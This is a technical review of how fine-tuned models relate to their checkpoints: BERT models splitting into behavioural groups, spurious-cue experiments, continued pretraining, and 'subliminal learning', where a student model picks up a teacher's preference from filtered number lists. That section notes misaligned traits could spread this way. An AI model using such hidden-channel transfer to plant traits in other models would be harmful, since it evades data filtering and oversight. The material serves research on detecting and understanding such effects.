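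Juneja and colleagues measured the gap for every pair and ran spectral clustering, a method for finding groups with small gaps inside them and large gaps between them. They found a group of 88 models and a group of 12. They repeated the experiment with 100 BERT models fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs to tell whether two questions are duplicates, and again found two groups. This time the diagnostic set was PAWS-QQP, which contains questions with their words rearranged, often changing the meaning.

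| Test | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| HANS, misleading word overlap (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| Quora Question Pairs (F1 score) | 87.9 | 87.2 |
| PAWS-QQP (F1 score) | 43.6 | 42.4 |

Both MNLI groups use shortcuts. The 12 models in the smaller group treat a sentence largely as an unordered set of words. The other 88 are more sensitive to syntax, but they tend to assume that any complete clause within a sentence is true. From "If the artist slept, the actor ran", they conclude that the artist slept. The smaller group does better on pairs like that. Juneja and colleagues attribute this to its failure to learn syntax rather than to a better strategy.

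The split also explains less of the behaviour than the averages suggest. Scores on the word-overlap pairs had a standard deviation of 11.0 points in the larger group and 3.3 in the smaller one. Based on these figures and the group averages, group membership accounts for about 29% of the variance across the 100 models, and the other 71% is variation within the groups. Some of the variation within groups is related to a model's position, since members of the larger group near the boundary behaved a little more like the smaller group. Two models with no appreciable barrier between them could still differ a great deal on HANS.

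On Quora Question Pairs, the behavioural difference between the groups is only 1.2 points. Relative to the spread within them, the groups differ more clearly on the ordinary test. Juneja and colleagues accept that word order may not be what separates them. On a third task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, one of 48 models differed clearly from the rest. It scored about the same as the others on ordinary examples and better than all of them on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

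Differences in neuron order probably don't explain the groups. Juneja and colleagues ran the alignment method from Git Re-Basin within each attention head, and it left the neuron order unchanged. They also considered whether all the models might sit around one round hill, in which case the gap would depend only on the distance between two models. Models in different groups were farther apart, but the gap grew with distance at a different rate within groups than between them, which doesn't fit a single round hill.

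The two groups stayed apart with more training. Juneja and colleagues measured the gaps at three stages of fine-tuning on Quora Question Pairs. Some models from the smaller group that lay near the boundary drifted towards the larger one. Models deep inside either group moved closer to its centre and became increasingly disconnected from the other group.

This is closer to a funnel than anything in the push experiments, where copies only drifted apart. However, Juneja and colleagues calculated these positions from the gaps between models, so a move towards the centre doesn't mean the weights moved closer together. They suggest that models fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint may tend to end up in a small set of basins rather than a single one, with the fine-tuning seed determining which.

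### Large steps and misleading cues

The BERT runs used standard settings, so they separated by chance, depending on the random seed. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) produced separation deliberately. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs and made its position indicate the correct class in a chosen share of the training images. They trained a network on these images, then fine-tuned it on photographs with no box. After trying to align the neurons of the original and fine-tuned networks, they tested the networks on the line between the two sets of weights.

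With a large learning rate, accuracy dropped partway along the line, and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. With a small or medium learning rate, there was usually no drop, and the network kept relying on the box. In one test, Lubana and colleagues took a network trained on images in which the box was informative 60% of the time and fine-tuned it on 2,500 clean photographs with a small learning rate. It then classified 75.8% of clean photographs correctly. But when they put the box for one class on a picture of something else, it chose the box's class 90.1% of the time. The clean photographs contained no box, so fine-tuning on them never penalized the network for using it.

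When the box revealed the class in every training image, however, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate. The original network had learned to ignore the photographs, so fine-tuning had no useful features to reuse and had to build new ones.

These experiments compare a network with the one it was trained from, whereas the BERT experiments compare networks fine-tuned from the same checkpoint. The learning rate seems to have a similar effect in the second case, since Wortsman and colleagues found barriers between CLIP models fine-tuned from one checkpoint mainly when the learning rate was high.

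Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two models rely on different features of the input if there is a barrier between them that no symmetry of the architecture can remove. They prove this for a simple network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. They don't claim the converse, so models that rely on different features could still be linearly connected. The conjecture is therefore consistent with the large differences within the groups of BERT models.

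They also turned the conjecture into a training method. It adds two terms to the usual loss on clean photographs. The first creates a barrier between the new network and the original by pushing the loss on boxed images between them up to a target of 1. The second pulls together the network's average internal representations of boxed and clean images of the same class. In the 60% test, the new network scored 74.1% on clean photographs and followed a misplaced box only 8.75% of the time, about the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Both terms were necessary, because a barrier alone makes the model different from its ancestor but doesn't determine which features it will use instead.

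### The cost of leaving

That network lost little accuracy on clean photographs because the feature it stopped using was misleading. A model loses more accuracy when it leaves a useful checkpoint's basin. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) tried to improve ensembles by spreading models fine-tuned from one checkpoint farther apart, because such models are often too alike to make a strong ensemble.

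They started from an existing method called snapshot ensembling. It fine-tunes one network, raises the learning rate to move the network away from its current solution, lowers the rate again so that the network converges, and saves a copy. The next cycle continues from that copy. With ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a high learning rate and long cycles moved the network out of the basin, since accuracy dropped along the straight line between the weights of the first and fifth copies. But the copies' test accuracy fell with each cycle, while their training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. The networks were overfitting the new dataset and losing the benefit of pretraining.

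The table gives the accuracy of ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-100 and on SUN-397, a set of scenes:

| How the five networks were made | CIFAR-100 | SUN-397 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning from one checkpoint | 85.65% | 62.23% |
| Snapshot ensembling, best settings | 86.04% | 63.63% |
| StarSSE, best settings | 86.30% | 64.20% |
| Fine-tuning from five separately pretrained checkpoints | 86.82% | 64.65% |

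StarSSE, a variant by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, starts every later copy from the first fine-tuned network, so the copies spread out around that network instead of moving farther away with each cycle. On CIFAR-100, where the team tested for barriers, the networks stayed in the basin at the best settings for both methods, so the gains came from exploring the basin more widely.

Being in different basins isn't harmful in itself. The best ensembles in the table came from separately pretrained checkpoints, whose descendants usually have barriers between them. The harm in the snapshot runs more likely came from long training on a small dataset, with nothing to preserve what the networks had learned from ImageNet. Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave open whether a better method could take networks out of the basin without this harm, but they suspect it would have to account for the pretraining loss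 as well as the loss on the new task.

### Continued pretraining

Developers also update base models by training them on large amounts of new text, which can move the weights a long way without overfitting a small dataset. Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) tested whether the updated model stays connected to the old one in *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*. They started with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, and trained it further on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news, in that order. Each stage lasted 12,500 steps, with 2,048 pieces of text per step.

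Researchers fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and each updated version on ChemProt, a task about relations between chemicals and proteins. They then tested 25 points on the line between the original's fine-tuned weights and those of each updated version. Performance dipped slightly near the midpoint. They also pretrained another RoBERTa from scratch and fine-tuned it on the same task, and performance dropped a lot in the middle of the line to that model. So models can share a basin even if they were fine-tuned from different checkpoints, as long as one checkpoint descends from the other.

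Performance dipped less between the original model and the version trained through all four stages than between the original and the version that stopped after the Amazon reviews, so more training didn't steadily weaken the connection. Qin and colleagues conclude that the kind of text matters more than the amount. News, the last stage, is the most similar to RoBERTa's original training data, and it may have moved the model back towards the original.

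In 2026, *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found that models' weights differed more from their base model's after long continued pretraining than after instruction tuning. It compared models by the cosine between their weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the cosine was at least 0.99 in all eight cases. Between Qwen2.5 base models and their programming and mathematics versions, which had gone through long continued pretraining, it was between 0.52 and 0.75. When the same study randomly reordered the neurons in one block of a base model, the cosine for the affected weights fell from about 1 to 0.002. The much higher cosines for the programming and mathematics models suggest that most of their neurons kept their places but changed what they compute.

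The study found a large rise in loss between the specialized models and their base, but it measured the rise from the specialized model's own loss instead of a mix of the losses at the two ends. Part of the rise could therefore reflect a difference in loss between the ends rather than a hump between them. Still, mixing the base model's version of just one block into the 1.5-billion-weight programming model raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats for 27 of the 28 blocks.

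These results don't directly contradict those for RoBERTa. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned both models on one task and then compared them only on that task, while the Qwen comparison used general text and no further fine-tuning. Two models could share a basin on ChemProt and still have a large barrier between them on general text.

The same training stage can also move one model much further than another. In the first version of Google's Gemma-2B, instruction tuning changed the weights by 61% of their original size on average, more than continued pretraining did in most of the Qwen models. In Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning changed them by only 4.9%. The study didn't measure the loss between the first Gemma-2B's instruction-tuned model and its base, so it is unknown whether the two were linearly connected.

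### Why did the BERT models split?

The BERT experiments are old and used small models. The 2026 survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* still gives the usual view that fine-tuning makes small changes that keep a model in the same loss basin as its base model. Whether the BERT models are an exception depends on what made them separate.

The new output layer may be one cause, since it starts from random weights. A model with two weights shows how this could matter. Let the output be $wv$, where $v$ is a pretrained feature and $w$ is the new output layer, and let the correct output be 1. Suppose the feature starts weak, at $v = 0.1$, and both weights are trained with small gradient steps. If $w$ starts at 0.5, training ends near $w = 1.06$ and $v = 0.94$. If $w$ starts at −0.5, training ends near $w = -1.06$ and $v = -0.94$. Both trained models output 1, but averaging their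 weights gives a model that outputs 0.

Two changes can prevent this split. If $w$ trains alone at first, it reaches 10 from either start, and the two runs become identical. If the feature is already strong, say $v = 1$, both starts lead to the same solution even when the weights train together.

Juneja and colleagues tried the first remedy on BERT by training the output layer with everything else frozen, then fine-tuning the whole network. The convexity gaps shrank, and the clear division into groups disappeared, though one slight outlier remained. This is good evidence that the new layer contributed to the split on MNLI. But the new layer can't be the only source of barriers, because the runs on the grammar task apparently all started with the same output layer, and one model still separated from the rest. Kwok and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo to generate text, which required no new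 layer, and it developed barriers after a single perturbation.

Longer pretraining, the toy model's second remedy, may be why RoBERTa behaved differently. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and found no clear groups, and it did much better than BERT on the word-overlap pairs. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT, so small size alone doesn't force a split. Juneja and colleagues suggest that BERT could have benefited from longer pretraining. But the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining doesn't reliably lower barriers.

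Size may still matter. Llama-3.2-1B was the smallest model that the 2026 study tested for barriers, and the only one with a barrier between its base and instruction-tuned versions. However, instruction tuning had changed its weights by 16%, compared with 4.5% for the 8-billion-weight Llama-3.1, so the barrier could be due to the amount of change rather than the model's size.

McCoy and colleagues' results most directly suggest that the explanation is ambiguous training data, in which the shortcut is rarely wrong. They propose training sets that cover more kinds of sentence as one way to make models generalize more consistently. Ambiguity helps to explain why models with the same MNLI score could differ on HANS, but it doesn't explain the barrier between some of them, because most of the variation on HANS was within the groups. One could test the role of ambiguity by adding pairs with misleading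 word overlap to MNLI, fine-tuning another 100 models, and checking whether the smaller group disappears.

Most tests so far compare only a few models, which makes it hard to tell whether large language models split in this way. If 12 of 100 models form a separate group, a randomly chosen pair has only a 21% chance of containing one model from each group. That may be why Qin and colleagues saw no barrier when they fine-tuned T5 on a similar task in 2022, though another possible reason is that T5 needed no new output layer. Even ten fine-tuning runs would have about a 28% chance of producing no model from a group of this size. No one seems to have tested a large language model with dozens of seeds and a diagnostic set like HANS.

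## Which part of a shared origin lets a trait pass from one model to another?

A shared checkpoint also affects what one model can learn from another. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference by training on text with no visible connection to that preference. They called this subliminal learning and published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

The experiment needs two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

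1. Give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time."
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

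The student then names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues got similar results with code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and with teachers that had learned the preference through fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour could pass to the student in the same way. But transfer largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

If only a copy of the teacher's own base can learn from the numbers, the hint in them must depend on something particular to that base's weights. By contrast, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Any model that had read the same sayings could pick up that hint.

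### What one gradient step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues proved that a shared start pushes the student towards the teacher, at least for one small training step. The argument is short when the student learns by reducing its squared error. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$, and suppose that learning the trait changed the teacher's weights by $\Delta_{\text{teacher}}$. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be a model's output on some unrelated input $x$, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of that output with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The student tries to reduce

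$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert f(x;\theta) - f(x;\theta_0+\Delta_{\text{teacher}})\big\rVert^2.$$

Before its first step, the student's output differs from the teacher's by about $-J\Delta_{\text{teacher}}$. The gradient of the loss is $J^{\top}$ times this difference, so a step of size $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The inner product of the two changes is then

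$$\Delta_{\text{teacher}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_{\text{teacher}}\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so this step never moves the student against the teacher's direction, whatever the input is. If the trait changed the teacher's output on $x$ at all, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction.

To connect the weights to behaviour, suppose also that the teacher learned the trait in a single small gradient step, so that $\Delta_{\text{teacher}} = -\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}$. The student's step then changes its own loss on the trait by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert J\Delta_{\text{teacher}}\rVert^2$, which is never an increase, so the student can get better at the trait without seeing an example of it.

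The proof uses the shared start twice. If the student starts from other weights $\theta_0'$, with derivatives $J'$, its first step becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{student}} \approx \eta\,J'^{\top}\big[f(x;\theta_0)-f(x;\theta_0')\big] + \eta\,J'^{\top}J\,\Delta_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The first term makes the student imitate the teacher's base, regardless of the trait. It vanishes only if the student and that base gave the same outputs before training. A control student trained on outputs from the teacher's untuned base would be changed only by this first term, so comparing the two students isolates the second. The inner product of the second term with the teacher's change is $\eta\,(J'\Delta_{\text{teacher}})\cdot(J\Delta_{\text{teacher}})$, which is no longer a square and can be negative.

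A trait can fail to transfer even when the teacher and student start with identical outputs. Suppose a network has one trainable weight, $h$, which starts at 0. Its trait output is $uh$ and its number output is $vh$, with $u$ and $v$ fixed. In the teacher, $u=v=1$, and learning the trait raises $h$ to 1, which also raises the number output to 1. A student with the same $u$ and $v$ can match that number output only by raising $h$ to 1, so it acquires the trait. A student with $u=1$ and $v=-1$ also starts with both outputs at 0, but it has to lower $h$ to −1 to match the teacher's number output, which lowers its trait output to −1.

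Gains and losses like these would cancel on average if different models linked numbers to animals at random, but the theorem doesn't imply that the links are random. Two models pretrained on similar text might share some of these links, and then a trait could pass between them without a shared starting point.

### More than one step

The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) study this gap in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, using a small image classifier that Cloud and colleagues introduced. The teacher learns to recognize handwritten digits with ten of its outputs, while a few extra outputs receive no training. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to copy the extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it also learns to recognize digits.

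Li and colleagues show that, in a single step, the student's digit outputs change by a matrix of the form $MM^{\top}$ times the direction that improves the teacher's answers. A matrix of this form can't reverse a direction, for the same reason that a square can't be negative. Over many steps, both models' weights drift, the two factors stop matching, and the guarantee against reversal no longer holds exactly.

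Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment while training 100 pairs of these classifiers for five epochs each. The students averaged 55.3% accuracy on real digits, though individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. The gradient for copying the extra outputs pointed partly in the same direction as the gradient for recognizing digits on 78% of the steps. The two were almost perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of only 0.0075.

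This tiny overlap accounted for nearly all the learning. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each update, accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the same as guessing, though the students still copied the extra outputs just as well. In this network, the effect behind the one-step theorem therefore persists well beyond one step, but a small classifier with random starting weights is very different from a pretrained language model.

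### Taking a shared origin apart

Two copies of a checkpoint share their random starting weights, pretraining data, data order, size and architecture. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied these separately, working mainly with Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million weights, and retrained variants of it. They fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal, then trained each student model on 10,000 lists of numbers from one teacher. Each student had a matched control, which was trained on numbers from an untuned model. They measured transfer by comparing the probability that the student and its control gave to the animal's name after phrases such as "My ideal animal is the".

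An experiment like this depends on knowing what the models share, and one set of models was mislabeled. The PolyPythias, which other researchers released in 2025, are retrained versions of Pythia models. Three of them, called "weight-seed" models, were supposed to have the same data order as Pythia-160M but different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that the three models' weights differed from the original's at step 0 but matched them exactly at step 1, as if someone had reset them. Embedding rows for unused tokens only shrink during training, and these rows still pointed in the same direction at the end as at step 1, so the models must have trained from the reset weights.

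The optimizer's state apparently still contained the first gradient, computed at the discarded weights. That made the "weight-seed" models slightly disturbed copies of Pythia-160M. By the end of pretraining, they were about as far from it as models with a different data order. This was an accidental version of the push experiment by Kwok and colleagues, in which tiny early disturbances also led to large differences. Tang and colleagues trained two new models with the original data order and starting weights that did differ.

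Transfer varied greatly between runs, so an average could have hidden it. Tang and colleagues instead counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. To see how many would occur by chance, they shuffled the labels of treated and control students 20,000 times and recounted. When the teacher and student shared neither starting weights nor data order, the count was 5,010, while 95% of the shuffles produced 586 or fewer. The count was also far above chance in every other condition.

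They repeated the experiment with versions of OLMo-1B pretrained on different collections of text. The last column gives the median rise over the matched control, in percentage points, among the exceedances only:

| Models | What teacher and student had in common | Runs that were exceedances | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
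| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | The finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

These medians leave out every run that failed to beat the controls. If eight of ten students didn't change and the other two gained 2 and 6 points, the median gain among the successes would be 4 points, but over all ten students the median would be zero and the mean 0.8. In the second row of the table, more than half the runs failed, so 6.0 points is typical only of the minority of runs that succeeded. The threshold for success also depends on the highest control in each comparison, so small differences between rows are hard to interpret.

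Even so, pairs that shared the same finished model had a clear advantage in both families, with more successful runs and a larger rise. Sharing only the starting weights helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo, where pairs with the same text and different starting weights did slightly better. Sharing data order may not help at all. Pythia pairs that shared only their data order had a higher median than pairs that shared neither data order nor starting weights, but they succeeded slightly less often.

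The smallest effects are real but modest. Before any fine-tuning, the models with 160 million weights gave the chosen animals probabilities of 0.11% to 1.24%, so a rise of 0.8 percentage points could roughly double the probability of some animals and still leave it very low. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training on numbers, which damaged the student's general ability to predict text, while OLMo's language ability barely suffered.

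### When the student sees the teacher's probabilities

In the number experiments, the student sees only the numbers that the teacher happened to choose. Developers also train small models on a teacher's full probabilities, which contain much more information. Tang and colleagues tested this with teachers that had learned from synthetic documents that people love bears. The student wrote continuations of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probability for every possible next token. The student then reduced

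$$\sum_{v} p_{\text{student}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{student}}(v)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(v)},$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, at each position in its own text.

Under this method, students with the same base as their teacher had no consistent advantage. The preference passed between models with different starting weights, data orders and pretraining text, between different sizes of Pythia, and between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In all, it passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from another base transmitted more than a teacher made from the student's own base.

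A likely reason is that the vocabulary includes the word "bear". Filters removed references to animals from the text, but the student could still learn directly from the raised probability of "bear" at each position. Tang and colleagues tested this with a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. When they removed 43 animal-name tokens from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply. Some transfer remained when the teacher and student had the same base, but there was almost none from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M.

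So the lack of a same-model advantage doesn't show that hidden signals pass equally well between any two models, because much of the signal in the full probabilities isn't hidden. When the animal names are removed, the limited evidence again favours a shared base, though other words related to bears may have remained in the calculation.

### A shared checkpoint can still be a poor teacher or student

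A shared starting checkpoint doesn't guarantee strong transfer. Tang and colleagues made teachers and students from checkpoints saved throughout Pythia's pretraining. When both came from the same early checkpoint, the teachers' numbers passed little of the preference to the students, even though the teachers had learned it almost perfectly. Transfer rose sharply only with checkpoints from later in pretraining.

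The abilities to transmit and acquire a preference developed separately. Teachers made from Pythia-160M's checkpoint at step 85,000 had more effect on students from later checkpoints than on students from their own. When students trained on full probabilities, teachers from step 2,000 could transmit a preference to students from much later in pretraining, but later teachers transmitted almost nothing to students from step 2,000.

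The one-step calculation suggests why these abilities can differ. Let $J'_{\text{trait}}$ contain the derivatives of the student's answer to a question about the trait. Apart from the imitation of the teacher's base, its answer changes by about

$$\eta\;J'_{\text{trait}}J'^{\top}\,(J\Delta_{\text{teacher}}).$$

The part in brackets depends only on the teacher and describes how the trait changed its outputs on the training text. The rest depends on how strongly the student's weights link that text to the trait. Neither part requires the two models to share any weights, but for the trait to pass, the student's links between text and trait have to fit the changes in the teacher's outputs.

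Tang and colleagues found a similar separation. In 13 grids of Pythia checkpoints, they explained 95% to 98% of the variation by multiplying one factor for the teacher's checkpoint by another for the student's, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were in training. The match between the models still mattered, as the correction reflects.

### What carries the trait?

The early explanations focused on the numbers themselves. In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token unavoidably raises that of another, so training on "087" might also make "owl" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still passes when the entangled tokens are left out. They traced this to what they called divergence tokens, which occur at the small fraction of positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different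 next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that hiding these tokens during training eliminates the effect.

The importance of number order seems to vary between models. In earlier work on GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling all the numbers across a teacher's replies sharply reduced transfer. Tang and colleagues went further and drew each number independently, matching only how often the teacher used it as the first number in a reply. These artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in three Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in four OLMo models.

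Other explanations concern the change inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in a particular direction when added to its internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that a system prompt works much like such a vector, and that the student learns to reproduce the vector. They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its activations with and without the cat prompt. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated transfer. Undoing the student's change along its own learned vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

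This account also explains why traits often fail to pass between different models. Adding a cat vector to a model makes it talk about cats, but also slightly changes the numbers it writes, in ways peculiar to that model. When Blank and colleagues steered Qwen and OLMo with their own vectors, each model became better at predicting numbers it had written while it had the trait. But OLMo's vector made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

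Hadley and Gultepe dispute part of this. They found that students of steered teachers learned to imitate the steering vector, but students of teachers with a system prompt did not. However, Blank and colleagues compared their students with a vector that measured the effect of the system prompt itself, while Hadley and Gultepe used one built from requests such as "Tell me about cats". That may explain part of the disagreement, but Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on numbers from a prompted teacher.

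Their other main experiment supports the idea that the links between numbers and animals are accidents of a model's weights. They added random noise to a model and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened the links if they were meaningful. They don't claim that noise is the only cause, but the result fits a theorem in which the teacher and student must share arbitrary links.

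Learning those links takes a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats recovering a known steering vector as a noisy inverse problem, which means inferring a cause from imperfect effects. Suppose moving the student by 1 in some direction changes its output by only 0.01, and random sampling adds an error of 0.1 to the target output. In the first gradient step, the error contributes only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 times the step size. But a student trained until it matches the target moves 0.1/0.01 = 10 too far in that direction. The first step can therefore point in the right direction even if the student ends up in the wrong place.

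### Is it an artefact of LoRA?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA's low-rank corrections. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened at higher and lower ranks, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 12.9% of the time with an empty one.

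Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights or when they used plain gradient descent, which has one step size for every weight. They concluded that transfer between language models requires both low-rank training and an optimizer such as Adam.

Tang and colleagues found exceptions to both conditions. With LoRA, plain gradient descent transferred the preference at least as well as AdamW, a variant of Adam, once they had raised gradient descent's step size several hundredfold. Gradient descent also transferred the preference, though more weakly, when they trained all of Pythia-160M's weights. AdamW failed there at all eight step sizes they tried. Students that acquired the preference also lost some of their general ability to predict text.

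LoRA therefore makes the effect much easier to produce, but the effect can occur without it. So a failed transfer between different models may be due to how the student was trained. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) looked for the system prompt that best explained a set of numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, they identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. They could also recover the trait from data that had no effect on a student trained in the usual way. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix (the table that turns each token into numbers) or added meaningless tokens to its system prompt, some of the students that had previously failed to acquire the trait did acquire it.

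### Necessary, or only helpful?

Transfer doesn't require any part of a shared origin that Tang and colleagues varied. Even in the harder experiments with numbers, preferences passed in both directions between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, and between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B. A shared basin can't be necessary either, because models with different numbers of weights have no straight line between them. Their layers also differ in size, so reordering the neurons, which can align some separately trained networks, wouldn't make their weights match. But all the pairs had similar or compatible tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, and it isn't clear how well numbers would transmit a preference between models with incompatible ones.

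Repeating the pretraining recipe does not reproduce the full advantage of a shared checkpoint. Tang and colleagues pretrained Pythia-160M again with the same starting weights, data order and version of the training software. They used eight GPUs instead of the original 32, which changed the order in which gradients were added and therefore the rounding errors. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same starting weights but different data orders.

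This suggests that a trait passes from teacher to student mainly because both start from the result of the same pretraining run, including the accidental links it left between numbers and animals. Fine-tuning evidently preserves enough of those links for one model to influence another. A shared checkpoint doesn't by itself guarantee shared preferences, since the student didn't have the teacher's preference before training on the teacher's numbers.

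## How much behaviour depends on the pretraining run, and how much on the fine-tuning seed?

If each pretraining run leaves its own accidental traits in a model, models fine-tuned from one run should behave more alike than models fine-tuned from separate runs of the same recipe. Any two fine-tuned models differ a little, so researchers can't measure the difference in likeness from a single pair. They need several pretraining runs and several fine-tunings of each, changing only the random choices. Statisticians call this a nested design because each fine-tuned model belongs to only one run.

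### Splitting the variance

Let $y_{ij}$ be the score of the $j$-th model fine-tuned from run $i$. The usual model is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + s_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all runs and seeds, and the run effect $r_i$ is how far the models from run $i$ lie above or below it on average. The seed effect $s_{ij}$ is what remains, the difference between one model and the average for its run. If the two effects are independent, their variances add up to the total, and the run's share is

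$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_s^2}.$$

Suppose run effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and seed effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. The variances are 9 and 4, so the run accounts for 9/13, or 69%, of the total variance. The difference between two models has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8 points, if they come from the same run, and $\sqrt{26}$, or 5.1 points, if they come from different runs.

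In a real experiment, the average score for a run also contains some luck from the seeds. With five fine-tunings per run, the averages in this example have a variance of $9 + 4/5 = 9.8$. Many papers report an F statistic, which is the variance of the run averages, multiplied by the number of fine-tunings $n$, and divided by the variance within runs. It is about 1 when the run makes no difference. In this example it is $5 \times 9.8/4 = 12.25$, and the run's share follows from

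$$\rho \approx \frac{F-1}{F-1+n} = \frac{11.25}{16.25} = 69\%.$$

The share covers only the differences that random choices create. All the models in such an experiment have the same architecture, pretraining data and fine-tuning data, so behaviour determined by these adds nothing to either variance. For example, all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models failed on the passive sentences, which leaves almost no variance to split. A share of 69% therefore doesn't mean that the pretraining run determines 69% of a model's behaviour.

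### Twenty-five runs of BERT

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, repeated BERT's pretraining 25 times. Each run lasted 2 million steps on the same books and Wikipedia text. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint five times on MNLI and on several other language tasks.

On the HANS sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy varied over a range of nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining run. Sellam and colleagues also counted how often two models gave the same answer to the same example. The table turns their figures into disagreement:

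| Test | Two models from one run | Two models from different runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 7.8% | 11.9% | 66% |
| HANS, misleading pairs | 11.7% | 18.1% | 65% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 65% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 5.0% | 5.9% | 85% |
| RTE (a second entailment task) | 25.7% | 27.0% | 95% |

About two thirds of the disagreement on HANS already appears between models that share a checkpoint. Sellam and colleagues stress that a new pretraining run reduces agreement by more percentage points on HANS's misleading pairs than on ordinary test data. But models from the same run also disagree more on those pairs, so that share is almost the same for MNLI.

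For a test with two possible answers, such as HANS, this ratio is the seed's share of the variance in single answers. If models answer yes to an example with probability $p$, the variance of the answer is $p(1-p)$, and two independently chosen models differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, twice the variance. This holds both within a run and across runs, so the factor of two cancels in the ratio. The fine-tuning seed therefore accounts for about 66% of the variance in single HANS answers, and the pretraining run for about 34%.

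### Single answers and average scores

The pretraining run can account for little of the variance in single answers but most of the variance in average scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions. Models from run A answer each question correctly with probability 60%, models from run B do so with probability 50%, and the fine-tuning seed independently determines whether each answer is correct. Two models from run A will differ in whether they are correct on 48% of the questions. A model from run A and one from run B will differ on 50%, so comparing models from different runs adds little disagreement on single answers.

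The independent successes and failures largely cancel over 10,000 questions, so nearly all models from pretraining run A score within one point of 60%, and nearly all from run B score within one point of 50%. If half the models come from each run, the run accounts for 99% of the variance in scores.

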